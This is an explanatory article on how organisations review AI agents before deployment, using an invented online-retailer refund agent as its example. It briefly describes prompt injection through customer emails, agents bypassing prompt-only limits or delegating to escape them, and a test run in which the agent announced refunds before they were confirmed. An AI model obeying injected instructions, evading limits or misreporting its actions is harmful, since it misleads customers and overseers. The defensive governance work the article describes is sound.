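# Council review of AI agents before deployment: what is examined and which tests are expected

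## What a pre-deployment council review is

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions, usually through software tools, to reach a goal. Companies use agents to answer customers, fix code, close helpdesk tickets and move data between business systems. An agent's mistakes, such as deleting a record, emailing the wrong client or making a wrong payment, can have lasting effects. Many organisations therefore have a council review an agent before it goes live. The council is whichever body approves, limits or refuses the deployment, and it may be called a board, committee or advisory group.

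The council decides whether an agent may act in a particular workflow, with its own users, data and legal setting, and with specific permissions for what it may read, change, send or spend. The evidence is mostly test results, along with a description of the controls around the agent. Approval applies only to that combination of agent, workflow, permissions and evidence. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook produced with the consultancy Capgemini, applies this rule in its authorization record, the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile, so an organisation that uses one agent in two workflows may need two profiles.

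### The parts of an agent

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), notes that specialists have no agreed definition of an agent. It instead describes features that most agents share: they plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that the user sets. The World Economic Forum distinguishes agents from ordinary automation by who fixes the steps. A job may suit an agent if people can state the goal and the constraints but not every step in between, whereas a job with every step scripted in advance is automation, even if the script is complicated.

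Most agents now in use have a large language model at the centre. On its own the model only produces output, typically text. Four other things turn it into an agent:

- Instructions tell the model, in ordinary language, what its role is and what it should avoid.
- Tools let it act on other systems, for example by searching a database, writing a file or making a payment.
- Memory holds information from earlier steps or earlier sessions.
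- Surrounding software, which engineers call scaffolding, connects all of this and runs it.

In a run, the scaffolding typically sends the model its instructions, the user's request and anything relevant from memory. The model then requests a tool call, such as an account lookup. The scaffolding checks whether the agent may use that tool and, if so, runs it and returns the result to the model, which generates the next step. The loop continues until the model reports that it has finished or a control stops it.

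IMDA also counts the controls and the activity log as core components. The controls are limits on access, automatic checks on the agent's behaviour, and points where a person must approve an action. IMDA added these components in the May 2026 version, which drew on feedback from more than 60 companies. The addition makes sense for a council, because removing an agent's approval step changes what the council is approving.

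### Why the whole system goes to the council

Even good test scores for a model leave most of the council's question unanswered. In its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), NIST, the US standards agency, defines an agent system as at least one generative model plus the scaffolding that equips it with tools. In the same notice, it asks developers and users of agents how the security risks vary with the model's capability, the scaffolding, the tools, the hosting and the use case.

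IMDA gives the example of a software engineering agent. In its most restricted form, the agent can see a list of files but must ask before opening any, and it has no web access. In its freest form, it browses the web, writes code, runs tests and deploys the result without asking. Both versions could run on the same model, in which case they would share the same benchmark scores.

The World Economic Forum claims that the risk in deploying an agent often depends more on the architecture than on the model, for example on whether the agent can send messages outside the organisation, modify records, export data or trigger financial actions. Its playbook draws on working-group meetings, workshops and interviews, so the claim is practitioners' judgement and not a count of incidents. The reasoning hardly needs incident data, though, because an agent with no access to a payment system cannot make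 a payment, however capable its model is.

A tool inventory is less informative for some agents. A computer-use agent has one main tool, a computer with a browser, but can use it to do nearly anything a person at the same screen could do. A council therefore has to look at which accounts the agent has logged in to and which sites it can reach.

The model still matters, because many of an organisation's agents may share it, and the World Economic Forum warns that a single weakness in it can then spread to all of them at once. In a group of agents, components that each pass their own checks can still break policy when they work together, so the Forum treats cooperating agents as one system for approval.

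### Capability and authority

Capability is what the agent can do, whether or not anyone allows it to. Authority is what the organisation permits it to do in a given deployment, such as read, write, send, pay or delete. Authority can include speaking on the organisation's behalf and, where someone has explicitly granted it, making binding commitments.

Dayos, a Singapore automation company whose case IMDA describes, runs an agent on its internal IT requests. When a connection between two systems fails, the agent can check the logs, query the systems involved, identify the probable cause and write up a fix, but it has no authority to apply the fix until a qualified engineer signs off. It resets passwords once the user confirms, with no engineer involved, and it does not handle security changes at all. Dayos set these limits before launch by scoring each type of ticket on how bad an error would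 be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

Capability and authority call for different work from a council. Testing reveals a system's capability, but someone has to decide its authority and record that decision. In their foreword to the World Economic Forum playbook, the sponsors report that organisations understand what an agent can do but struggle to define what it should be authorized to do. This seems to overstate how well organisations understand capability. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, treats a one-time measurement of a frontier model's capabilities as a lower bound, because better scaffolding or prompting may later draw out more. A customer has even less reason than the developer to treat such a measurement as an upper limit.

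An agent can also end up with more access than the council approved. Suppose the council approves an agent to read customer records, and an engineer then gives it a login that can also edit them. The World Economic Forum therefore asks for a technical enforcement point for every boundary in the approval. In its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, IMDA prefers approval steps that the system itself enforces, since an agent may bypass or "forget" a limit that exists only in its prompt.

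The World Economic Forum proposes that when one agent calls on another, the second agent should use only the permissions both agents share. If the first may read and edit a database, and the second may read it and send email, the second may only read the database while working for the first. Without such a rule, an agent could get around its own limits by delegating to another agent.

### Build time, deployment and runtime

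Build time is the whole period before live operation, including the design, the choice of tools and permissions, the construction of controls and the test runs. Deployment puts the agent into live operation with the settings that the council approved. Runtime is the period after deployment, when the agent works on real tasks with real effects. Programmers often use "runtime" for any moment when a program is executing, but here it excludes test runs at build time. Those take place in a sandbox, a test environment that imitates the live one but prevents lasting effects.

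"Build-time council review" is a descriptive phrase, not the name of a fixed standard, and some engineers would find it odd. In Microsoft's *Shift-Left Governance*, a tutorial for an open-source toolkit, the build is one stage in a pipeline that runs from a programmer's first saved change to release. Automatic checks at that stage scan for leaked passwords and known vulnerabilities, validate policy files and analyze compiled code. The only sign of human review in the pipeline comes at an earlier stage, where software confirms that the person submitting a change has completed a checklist covering security, privacy, responsible AI and several other reviews.

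Other companies use the term "build-time review" broadly. *Build-Time Flow*, documentation from the agent-controls vendor Dynamo AI, applies it to an examination of what an agent can reach and which controls it needs before it acts through tools. A council needs this broad sense because it judges the permissions, the business setting and the test results together, and an automated code check covers only part of that.

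Much of what a council approves at build time takes effect after launch. For example, a council may require a person to approve every refund above a certain sum. A runtime control, which acts while the agent is working, then applies that rule to each refund.

### Who does the reviewing

In an organisation that deploys agents, the council decides whether a particular agent may work in a particular setting, and with what permissions. Salesforce, which sells business software, calls it an AI committee and lists council, center of excellence and advisory board as other names. The members usually come from several departments. Technology Record (2026) calls for leaders from legal and compliance, security and privacy, data, engineering, the business side and responsible AI. Their job is to define who may make which decisions, and where a disputed or high-risk case goes next.

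In US government agencies, an AI governance board decides how the whole agency coordinates and governs its use of AI, which is a broader job than ruling on one agent. In an April 2025 memorandum, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, told the larger agencies to convene such boards within 90 days, according to Jones Day's *OMB Directs Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption and Devise Governance Strategy*. OMB also told agencies in the memorandum to adopt AI faster, so the boards are under pressure to get systems into use as well as to restrain them.

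At an AI developer, a safety committee decides or advises whether a new model or product is safe enough to release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the company's leadership accepts or rejects them. A committee of OpenAI's board can also delay a major release over safety concerns, according to the company's update for the Paris AI summit (OpenAI, 2025).

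Customers still need to review an agent that its developer has approved. The severe harms OpenAI considers include a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A bank's council worries about such harms too, but it also has to consider whether an agent might send one client's statement to another. The developer's committee has never seen the bank's systems or the permissions the bank intends to grant. Some companies are both developers and customers, including Microsoft, which sells AI products and uses agents in its own staff's work. Its published material shows fairly clearly how councils came to review agents.

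### From use cases to agents

Review before release predates the current generation of agents. Microsoft set up an Office of Responsible AI in 2019, and the office decided that every AI initiative at the company should receive an impact assessment, according to Microsoft's *Guiding hands*. Groups of volunteers in different departments became official reviewers. An internal portal now logs each project, brings in reviewers when needed, and guides developers through an initial impact assessment and a final one before release.

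*Creating an AI Council* (Gatimu, 2024), a Microsoft guide for customers, describes a council that would "review and approve the AI use cases and projects" proposed by business units. The council would judge each proposal on its feasibility, desirability, viability, benefits and risks. A core team from functions such as legal, risk, data and human resources would do the daily work, with advice from internal and external experts. A steering committee of senior executives would be accountable for the council's direction. The guide recommends audits, tests of accuracy and robustness, and many documents, including data sheets, model cards and consent forms.

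Its twelve pages do not mention agents. Gatimu was writing about generative AI such as Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and the recommended documents do not include a list of what the system may edit, send or pay for. The omission seems reasonable for its time. When an assistant drafts a letter and a person reads it before sending, a council can learn most of what it needs to know from the use case. When the system sends the letter itself, the council also has to ask who can receive letters, what limits apply and who can stop the system.

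Microsoft's IT organisation now sorts its internal agents partly by that difference. Under the policy in Microsoft's *Empowering employees and protecting your organization through agent governance*, an agent that only retrieves and presents information needs no review. A custom agent, which may read or write data in other systems, must pass reviews for security, privacy, accessibility and responsible AI, and a check of the environment where it was built, before it enters the company-wide catalog. Microsoft also submitted an agent that answers staff questions about IT, human resources and facilities to European works councils, which represent employees, because the agent could access sensitive personal information.

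The exemption for read-only agents depends on the company's files having the right access settings. Microsoft reasons that such an agent inherits its creator's access and so cannot expose more than existing data controls allow. If file permissions are careless, an exempt agent could surface documents that nobody meant to share. The World Economic Forum's criteria for formal review could catch some of these cases. Under them, an employee's experiment should be reviewed once it interacts with enterprise systems, operates across teams, or performs consequential events, meaning actions or outputs with significant legal, financial, security, safety or reputational effect.

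Advisers disagree about whether agents need a council of their own. Microsoft's *Governance and security for AI agents across the organization* warns against parallel structures. It says existing forums may be enough while an organisation has few agents, but the organisation should formalise accountability once several business units use them. In both cases it recommends that a named human role approve deployments. JumpCloud's *What is an Agent Governance Board (AGB)?* (2026), a glossary entry from an IT management vendor, argues for a specialist board, saying that a traditional change advisory board, which reviews planned changes to IT systems, cannot keep pace with agents. Neither company offers figures on which arrangement stops more bad deployments, and an organisation with two or three agents has little reason to set up a second committee.

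## The steps of a review, from request to decision

A review starts when a department asks to put an agent into live operation, and it ends with a signed record of what the agent may do. In between, the council registers the agent and assigns it a risk tier, which determines the tests and approvals the deployment needs. The council then examines the agent's permissions and controls, agrees a test plan and reads the results.

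The Agent Capability and Authorization Profile, from the playbook by the World Economic Forum and Capgemini, is a detailed model for these steps. It is a single document with seven sections that different people complete as the agent moves from design to release. Two named people give approval: a deployment owner, who answers for the agent's results in the workflow, and a risk owner, who approves the authority the agent receives and accepts the risk. Security and compliance staff also sign where the tier requires it. The playbook does not mention a council, but an organisation that has one can seat all of these people on it.

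In this invented example, an online retailer receives about 300 refund requests a day by email, and the average claim is $40. Its engineers have built an agent on a model bought from an AI developer. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, compares the claim with the refund policy, pays the refund and emails the customer. The customer service department wants the agent to refund up to $200 without asking anyone.

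### The seven sections and the two gates

Each section of the profile has a completion test, and sections D and E have one test for the design and another for the finished system.

| Section | The section is complete when |
|---|---|
| A. Identity and scope | The organisation has formally approved the agent's mission, its limits, the events that make it hand over to a person, and a named deployment owner. |
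| B. Operating context | The deployment owner has accepted a description of the whole workflow, its systems, classes of data and jurisdictions, and whether it crosses organisations or platforms. |
| C. Authority and consequential events | The team has sorted permissions into permitted, conditional and prohibited, given every consequential event a checkpoint and an approver, and set the initial limits and the requirements for widening them. |
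| D. Controls and enforcement | In design: every limit in C has a technical enforcement point, the company's access system governs all tools, and the agent's consequential events are traceable. In the live system: the controls work, nobody can bypass them in normal operation, and engineers have tested pausing the agent, revoking its access and shutting it down. |
| E. Evaluation evidence and promotion gates | In design: the risk tier has a written justification, and the required level of assurance follows from it. For release: the agent has met the thresholds for its tier, in repeatable tests tied to one exact configuration. |
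| F. Monitoring, incidents and change log | Supervision, alerts and logs are running, staff have practised escalation, the incident process works, and the log holds the starting configuration. |
| G. Sign-offs and re-authorization | The deployment owner, the risk owner and any required security or compliance staff have signed, and the dates and triggers for a new approval are set. |

An agent must pass two phase gates between the request and live operation. A phase gate is a point where a project may continue only if it meets stated conditions. At the design gate, sections A to C are finished, D and E exist as plans, F is empty, and G lists who will have to sign. The organisation must be able to describe the agent's work from end to end and show that the planned system can enforce every limit on it. The deployment owner and the risk owner must approve the draft before engineers put the controls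 into the production system.

At the release gate, the controls must work in the production system, the test results must reach the thresholds for the tier, monitoring and incident handling must be active, and every required approval must be on record. A team that fails either gate goes back to the earlier steps. The playbook lets each organisation set the amount of detail according to the risk, so an experiment can have a much less detailed profile than a business-critical agent.

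### Registration

The request should first show that the job needs an agent. The World Economic Forum recommends writing down the expected benefit before committing to a deployment, so that the organisation can compare it with the cost of governing the agent. Some of the retailer's refunds need no agent. If the courier reports a parcel lost, an ordinary program can match the report to the order and pay the refund. The case for an agent rests on messages in which customers describe a problem in their own words, mix up two orders or attach a photograph.

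The developers then supply an agent card, a technical description of the agent's components, tools, memory and intended use. An article by the World Economic Forum (2025) compares the card to a résumé because managers read it before they bring the agent into the organisation. Two older documents serve a similar purpose. A model card covers a model's training data, test results and known limitations, and a system card covers the larger application built around the model. None of these documents records what an agent may do in a particular job, so the council cannot use a vendor's card in place of its own profile.

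Registration also gives the agent an identity. IMDA recommends that each agent have a unique identity linked to a responsible person, department or supervising agent. It also recommends that a central system issue and track all identities and their permissions. Otherwise an organisation can lose count of its agents and leave old logins active. The retailer creates a separate login for the refund agent. If the agent used a clerk's login, the payment records would not show whether the agent or the clerk had paid a refund.

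### Setting the risk tier

IMDA treats risk as a combination of impact, meaning how bad the result would be, and likelihood. Its framework lists these factors that raise impact:

- The work tolerates little error, as with payments, or many critical processes depend on the agent.
- The agent can reach sensitive data, which is worse if it keeps the data in memory between sessions.
- It can reach systems outside the organisation.
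- It can change data as well as read it, or has a wide range of tools.
- Its actions are hard to undo. An agent can reschedule a meeting it booked wrongly, but it cannot take back an email to a customer.

Likelihood rises with the agent's autonomy, the complexity of its task and its exposure to outside systems. It also rises if another company supplies or runs the agent, because the organisation can see and control less. It rises too if the system is complex, such as when several agents pass work to each other.

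Outside access counts towards both impact and likelihood. It raises impact if the agent can send data out, because the agent could leak it. It raises likelihood if the agent reads outside material, because an outsider could plant instructions for the agent in an email or web page, an attack called prompt injection.

The refund agent does badly on most of the impact factors. It handles names, addresses and purchase histories, it pays out money, and its payments and emails are hard to reverse. Every message it reads comes from outside, and some customers have a reason to cheat. In its favour, the task is short, a single agent does it, and each refund is small. But if the agent wrongly paid $200 on all 300 requests in a day, the retailer would lose $60,000.

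IMDA gives no formula for combining the factors and sets no tiers, but two companies in its case studies have set their own tiers. At Dayos, the automation company, the IT helpdesk agent handles 60% of tickets alone, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. Another 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent does not handle the remaining 10%. The case study reports savings of $121,000 a year in licence costs but no error rate, so it does not show whether Dayos assigned tickets to the right tiers.

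The drug company MSD assigns each agent as a whole to one of five levels of agency. Agents at the lower levels get a light review, those in the middle get an AI impact assessment, and those at the higher levels get an enterprise architecture review, with testing where appropriate. MSD is also building software that enforces policy at runtime, and will not enable the higher levels of autonomy until the software is in place.

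Dayos's method suits an agent whose tasks differ widely in risk, because one tier for the whole agent would be too strict for a password reset or too loose for a security change. MSD's method lets a council set the amount of review work without first studying every action. The World Economic Forum profile combines the two, with one tier for the deployment and a separate register of consequential events.

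In the playbook, the tier determines the level of assurance, which in turn determines the tests, the pass thresholds and the approvals. The tier also caps the authority that the agent may start with. The playbook advises organisations to fit agent tiers into the risk categories they already use for technology or security, so that auditors can apply familiar methods. The invented retailer has three:

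- A low-tier agent, such as one that searches the staff handbook, needs a manager's approval and a short standard test.
- A medium-tier agent goes to the full council, with tests on the retailer's own cases and an attempt by the security team to break its limits.
- A high-tier agent also needs an outside evaluation and the approval of the executive board.

The refund agent is in the medium tier, mainly because the retailer can cap its payments. A council can assign a provisional tier at registration to decide who should take part in the review, but the playbook puts the final classification after the system is designed because the council cannot judge how much harm an agent might do until it knows which controls the agent will have. The classification also depends on those controls working. If the payment cap turned out not to work, the refund agent would belong in the high tier.

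### Permissions and controls

The World Economic Forum asks for a register entry for each consequential event, listing the action, why it matters, whether it is reversible, the checkpoint, the approver and the escalation route. Deciding which checkpoints need a person is the hard part. IMDA lists sending communications and making payments among the irreversible actions for which organisations should consider human approval. If the retailer applied that advice strictly, a clerk would have to approve every email and refund, and the retailer would save little. But IMDA also describes arrangements in which a person approves only payments above a set amount, and the World Economic Forum accepts fixed software rules as checkpoints when volumes are high.

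The retailer settles on a threshold of $50. Software checks each refund below that amount, and a clerk approves refunds from $50 to $200. The department's first draft capped each refund at $200, which would have allowed three $150 refunds on the same order, or $450 in total, so the final version caps the total refunded per order.

| Action | Status | Checkpoint or control |
|---|---|---|
| Read the orders, deliveries and past refunds of the customer in the open case | Permitted | The order system limits lookups to that customer and logs them |
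| Email that customer with a question or an update | Permitted | The email tool uses approved templates and takes the address from the order |
| Pass a case to staff | Permitted | None |
| Refund up to $50 in total on an order | Conditional | The payment system checks the order, earlier refunds and the day's total |
| Refund more than $50 and up to $200 in total on an order | Conditional | A clerk approves the payment |
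| Refuse a refund | Conditional | A clerk confirms the refusal |
| Refund more than $200 in total on an order | Prohibited | The payment system rejects it and staff take the case |
| Pay any card other than the one the customer used | Prohibited | The payment system takes the card from the order |
| Change an order, an address or stored payment details | Prohibited | The agent's login cannot edit these records |
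| Email anyone else, or promise compensation | Prohibited | The email tool has no free address field and no such template |

The retailer's lawyers ask for a clerk to confirm each refusal, because a wrong one may break consumer law and the customer may never complain. Refusals are easy to leave off such a list because the agent appears to do nothing.

Next the council checks whether the controls would hold against an attacker. Dynamo AI's build-time review checks for risky combinations of four capabilities: access to private data, intake of untrusted content, communication with outsiders, and the ability to change records. The refund agent has all four. A customer's email might contain hidden instructions to send another customer's address to a stranger. For this risk, IMDA recommends taint tracing, which maps every route untrusted data can take through the system. In the retailer's map,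 the customer's message reaches the model, whose output reaches the email and payment tools. The engineers cannot stop customers from writing in, so they restrict what the tools will accept. Even if the model follows the hidden instructions, the order system will not return another customer's record and the email tool will not send messages to a stranger.

An agent's spending needs a separate limit. The World Economic Forum suggests spending caps, rate limits and a maximum cost per task, partly because an agent stuck in a loop can run up large bills for computing alone. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company in one of IMDA's cases, also limits which data its payroll agent can use. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that specifies which employee records the agent may use and the most it may transfer in total. Secure hardware blocks anything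 outside those terms.

IMDA also advises that nobody should give an agent more authority than they hold themselves. A team leader who may approve refunds only up to $100 cannot authorise the refund agent to pay $200, so someone more senior at the retailer has to grant that permission.

### The test plan and the design gate

At the design gate, the council has no test results. It has to judge whether the agent would be acceptable if it worked as designed, and whether the planned tests would show whether it does. The team therefore chooses the tests and sets the pass marks before anyone runs the tests. A team that has already seen a disappointing score will be tempted to decide it was good enough.

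The World Economic Forum wants evidence that the agent is useful as well as safe, such as a comparison with human performance or a shorter turnaround, set against the cost of running it. For the refund agent, the council demands:

- decisions at least as accurate as the clerks' on the same past cases, for which senior refund staff have agreed the right answers;
- no payment above a limit or to another card, and no disclosure of another customer's data, in any test;
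- an attempt by the security team to manipulate the agent through customer emails;
- a demonstration that staff can pause the agent, revoke its access and take over its open cases;
- the cost per case, including the clerks' time.

The accuracy requirement allows for some mistakes, because clerks make them too. Ordinary software enforces the limits, so even one breach would mean that the software is faulty, and none is allowed.

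The council sends the profile back once because, in the draft, a second AI model was the only check that each refund went to the original card. Under the playbook, AI-based oversight cannot be the sole safeguard for a critical boundary, and a message that misled the agent might also mislead the second model. The engineers move the check into the payment system, and the deployment owner and risk owner approve the revised design. The change takes little work because the agent is not live yet.

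### Test results and the release gate

The team now builds the controls and runs the planned tests in a sandbox. The World Economic Forum requires each result, including those for the consequential events in section C, to carry a version number and belong to one system configuration. If the engineers switch to a newer model after testing, the council has results for an agent the retailer no longer plans to use.

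The council also needs some of the underlying trajectories, which are full records of individual agent runs, including the steps, tool calls, results and final output. Dynamo AI points out that trajectories show what an agent did in real or representative sessions, whereas a tool inventory shows what it could do. If the refund agent never uses one of its tools in any test, the simplest course is to remove that tool.

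Suppose the refund agent passes every test of its limits and handles late and missing parcels as well as the clerks do, but does worse on damaged goods, where it has to judge photographs. The trajectories also show that in a few runs it told a customer the money was on its way before the payment system had confirmed the refund. The final outcome was correct each time, so a score based on outcomes alone would have missed the problem.

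The release gate also covers the organisation. The playbook requires a named operations owner on call, supervisors who understand the agent's limits, and escalation routes that people have tried out. It also warns that frequent checkpoints can turn into routine approvals when people have too many to read. The retailer can estimate that load in advance. If one claim in five is above $50, clerks would have about 60 payments a day to approve at full volume, plus the refusals. If the retailer has nobody free to read them properly, the checkpoint will not provide a real check.

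### Who supplies the evidence and who signs

The World Economic Forum wants a named person for each of five decisions: what the agent's role is, how much authority it gets, who accepts the risk, who supervises consequential events, and who approves later changes. At the retailer, the work divides as follows:

- The developers supply the agent card, the known limitations, the control design and the technical test results.
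- The head of customer service, as deployment owner, describes the workflow and requests the permissions.
- Senior refund clerks, as subject experts, define a correct decision and pick out the awkward cases.
- The security team maps the possible attacks and tries to carry them out.
- Legal and compliance staff check the refusal process, the email templates and the use of personal data.
- The finance director, as risk owner, justifies the tier and accepts or rejects the remaining risk.

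Real councils have a similar mix. The council at the software company Celonis includes legal, engineering, product, security, compliance and ethics staff, according to Workday's *Static AI Policy Is No Longer Enough*. In another of IMDA's cases, the accounting firm PwC Singapore divides responsibility for a report-drafting system. The business owner confirms that the use is appropriate, a technology risk team supports the risk assessment and advises on controls, the development team builds and monitors the system, and the users review each draft.

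The builders have to take part because they know the system best. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) notes in *Independent Evaluations* (2024) that an organisation assessing its own system benefits from having access to relevant material. NTIA treats self-assessment as a frequent starting point for independent evaluation and considers both important.

Builders should not be the only judges of their own agent. They usually want it released, and they tend to test for the failures they thought of while designing it. If a refund agent's engineers assumed that customers write about one order at a time, each of their test messages will probably mention only one order.

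The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US bank regulators, recommends that banks subject their models to "effective challenge", a critical analysis by people with the expertise to understand a model, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get it changed. The guidance is not binding, and it excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing, so for agents it is only an analogy. The analogy is useful because a council can lack any of these qualities. For example, its lawyer may not have the expertise to follow an agent's trajectory, or its security analyst may be too junior to stop the head of sales from dismissing an objection.

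By this standard, the World Economic Forum's arrangement has a weakness. It gives the main responsibility for test evidence to the department that requested the agent, working with developers and subject experts, and that department is hardly more independent than the builders. The risk owner and the risk, security and compliance staff therefore have to provide the independent challenge, and they need to see the trajectories as well as a summary. A small company without such staff can ask an engineer from another team to choose some of the test cases and keep them from the builders until test day.

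According to the playbook, organisations should settle in advance who decides when the operations owner and the risk owner cannot agree. Because the playbook requires every listed signature before release, each signatory effectively has a veto. This protects a lone security officer better than a majority vote would, but it also lets one cautious member block an agent indefinitely unless someone senior can settle the dispute.

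### The possible decisions

A council can approve the agent as requested, approve it with limits, send it back for more work or refuse it. The World Economic Forum playbook describes approval and sending back, but does not describe refusal at either gate. Teams repeat the earlier steps until the profile is "complete and approvable". The lack of a refusal option is a gap, because some proposals will never be approvable. IMDA says that not all use cases suit agents, and Dayos bans agents from making security changes, which is a standing refusal for one class of work. A council that can only ask for revisions may eventually approve a bad proposal because people are tired of reviewing it.

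Sending a request back makes sense when the team can fix the fault or has not yet run a test. Refusal is better when the remaining risk would be too high even if everything worked as designed. If customer service had asked for an agent that could refund any amount to any card, more testing would not have helped, because the permission itself would have been too risky.

Approval with limits lets an organisation start before it has evidence for everything it wants to do. IMDA recommends a gradual rollout by users, tools or systems. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, first gave coding agents only to its own staff, for lower-risk systems and without connections to external tool servers, while it built the logging and other controls for a wider release. The Federal Reserve similarly allows banks to use ordinary models before validation is finished if the need is urgent, but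 says the bank should tell the people affected about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely.

Every approval also involves accepting residual risk, the risk that remains after the controls are in place. Because some risk will always remain, IMDA advises deciding whether it is tolerable. It helps to describe the risk concretely for the person signing. The finance director learns very little from "moderate financial risk", but can weigh the savings against a sum of money and a description of how the retailer might lose it.

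The retailer's council approves the refund agent with limits:

- The agent handles late and missing parcels only, and clerks keep all claims about damaged goods.
- It takes one request in ten, about 30 a day.
- It may refund up to $50 on an order after the software check, and up to $200 with a clerk's approval.
- Its refunds may not exceed $2,000 a day in total, after which all its cases go to staff.
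- The email tool announces a refund only after the payment system has confirmed it.
- The approval lapses after 90 days, and a new model, tool or type of claim needs re-authorization, meaning a new approval.

At an average of $40 a claim, 30 requests total about $1,200 a day, so the cap leaves room for a busy day but would quickly stop an agent that issued far too many refunds. The finance director accepts in writing that the agent will sometimes refund people who are not entitled to it, because software can confirm that an order exists but not that the parcel never arrived. In the worst case this costs $2,000 a day until someone notices, so the director also asks for a daily check of the agent's refunds against normal levels. The department can apply later for the unsupervised $200 limit, using results from live operation.

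### The record

The completed profile is the record of the decision. The World Economic Forum intends it to be kept up to date in numbered versions, which can also be used to maintain a register of all the organisation's agents. The Forum eventually wants the profile to be machine-readable, so that software can enforce the permissions and people can see what changed between versions. Until then, someone has to copy the approved limits into the payment and access systems by hand, and a second person should check them, because a mistyped cap would undo much of the review.

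The record should also cover what the council did not accept. The Federal Reserve notes that good documentation helps a bank track recommendations, responses and exceptions. For the refund agent, the record should include the rejected draft with the AI-only card check, the weak results on damaged goods and the reasons for the $50 threshold. Without those notes, if a new head of customer service asks in six months why clerks still handle damaged goods, nobody might remember that the agent failed that test.

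The retailer's IT department activates the agent's live login only once all the signatures are in the profile, and it sets the login to expire on the same day as the approval.

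## How the review differs from ordinary software testing

Some of the evidence in the refund agent's profile could have come from any software project. For example, the engineers tested the payment cap they wrote by entering an amount and checking the response. Ordinary testing works best in cases like this, where a specification defines the right result and the same input always gives the same result. If a test passes today and fails tomorrow, someone has changed something, and the team can look for the change.

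A unit test checks one small piece of code, such as the function that adds up earlier refunds on an order. An integration test checks that pieces work together, for example that the payment system receives the total the order system calculated. Regression tests are existing tests that the team reruns after each change, in case it broke something that used to work. Security tests look for weaknesses such as a web form that lets an outsider run database commands.

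### What carries over to agents

Ordinary software tests suit most parts of an agent, because the tools, the access checks and the scaffolding are ordinary code. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) says its own tests complement unit, integration and system tests. Engineers can test the refund tool with no model attached. They can also test the scaffolding by replacing the model with a script that returns fixed replies, such as a request for a tool that does not exist or for a refund of minus $40. The scaffolding should handle the same reply the same way every time.

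Developers often test only part of the code that handles a model's output. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) studied ten widely used open-source agents and found that the projects' own tests ran an average of 44% of the lines in this code. Coverage varied widely, with 93% for Kimi Code, a coding agent, and 5% for RD-Agent, a research agent. When the researchers planted small artificial faults in the code, the tests caught an average of 34%. The researchers also used a tool that generates extra tests and found 122 bugs, 69 of which developers have confirmed.

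*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and Shin, 2026) examines 157 open-source agent projects and concludes that their tests and safeguards gave only partial protection against high-risk actions. A council should therefore ask for ordinary test results as well as agent-specific results.

### Automated checks before release

Microsoft's open-source Agent Governance Toolkit automates many of the ordinary checks. mosiddi (2026), in *Shift-Left Governance for AI Agents*, a post on a Microsoft blog, describes checks at four stages:

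- **Commit:** When a programmer records a change, software on the programmer's own machine looks for passwords in the code, unfinished sections and badly formed policy files.
- **Code review:** When the programmer asks to merge the change into the main project, the toolkit blocks new components with known vulnerabilities or unapproved licences. It also searches the project's whole history for leaked passwords.
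- **Build:** The toolkit scans the code for security faults, validates the policy files and tests the software that applies them.
- **Release:** The toolkit lists every component in the package, signs the package and records which source code it came from. Customers can then check that nobody has swapped or altered it.

Several checks run at more than one stage because programmers can bypass the early ones, for instance by editing a file directly on the project's website. The policy-file check guards against typos, which mosiddi points out can silently disable every rule that forbids something, so that the agent runs unprotected until someone notices.

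The council can read the reports from these checks fairly quickly, but they cover only part of what it needs to know. No check in the pipeline that Microsoft documents sends an agent a customer's message and evaluates the response, so an agent could pass them all and still refund the wrong people. The sign-off checklist at the code-review stage has a similar gap, because the software can count ticked boxes but cannot verify that anyone carried out the privacy review.

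### Where agents differ

| | Ordinary program | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Same input, second run | Same result | Possibly a different result |
| Right answer | Set by the specification | Often several acceptable answers |
| Route to the result | Written by programmers | Chosen by the model during the run |
| Text from outside | Data, unless there is a security flaw | May act as an instruction |
| Source of changes | Mostly the team's own releases | Also the model's supplier |
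| Reviewer's question | Does it meet the specification? | Does it work well enough, and should it have this authority? |

An agent can handle a message correctly once and wrongly the next time, even if nobody has changed anything, because models usually generate text partly at random. An ordinary test checks that input x produces output y, or f(x) = y. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) replaces this with P(f(x) meets φ) ≥ θ, where φ is the requirement and θ is the lowest acceptable success rate. The test can end in a pass, a fail or "inconclusive", which means the team has not run the case often enough to tell. The council needs to know how many times the team ran each case and should treat an inconclusive result as missing evidence.

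Many of an agent's tasks also have no single right answer. Two clerks may write different replies to the same customer, both good. Software engineers call the difficulty of deciding what counts as correct the oracle problem. Where no reference answers exist, IMDA advises organisations to write their own criteria for an acceptable answer. The council should read these criteria before it looks at the score, because the score depends on them. The score also depends on who applies the criteria. An AI grader may give longer answers higher scores, for example, so IMDA wants human experts to check a sample of its grades.

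An agent can also reach a good result through a faulty process. Programmers write the steps of an ordinary program, and testers can find them in the code, but an agent chooses its steps as it works. IMDA gives the example of an application that answers correctly even though it retrieved irrelevant documents. IMDA's agent framework also describes a trial by Google and Singapore government agencies in which an agent helped people apply for social assistance and often included unnecessary personal details. The agent's reasoning logs showed that it sometimes treated the details as relevant and sometimes assumed it had to include all the information it had.

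Besides reading trajectories, the council should therefore ask for tests of individual steps. The team may have to write these tests itself. According to *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026), free tools such as Microsoft AutoGen and MLflow record what an agent does but offer no testing beyond acceptance tests, which check the system from the outside.

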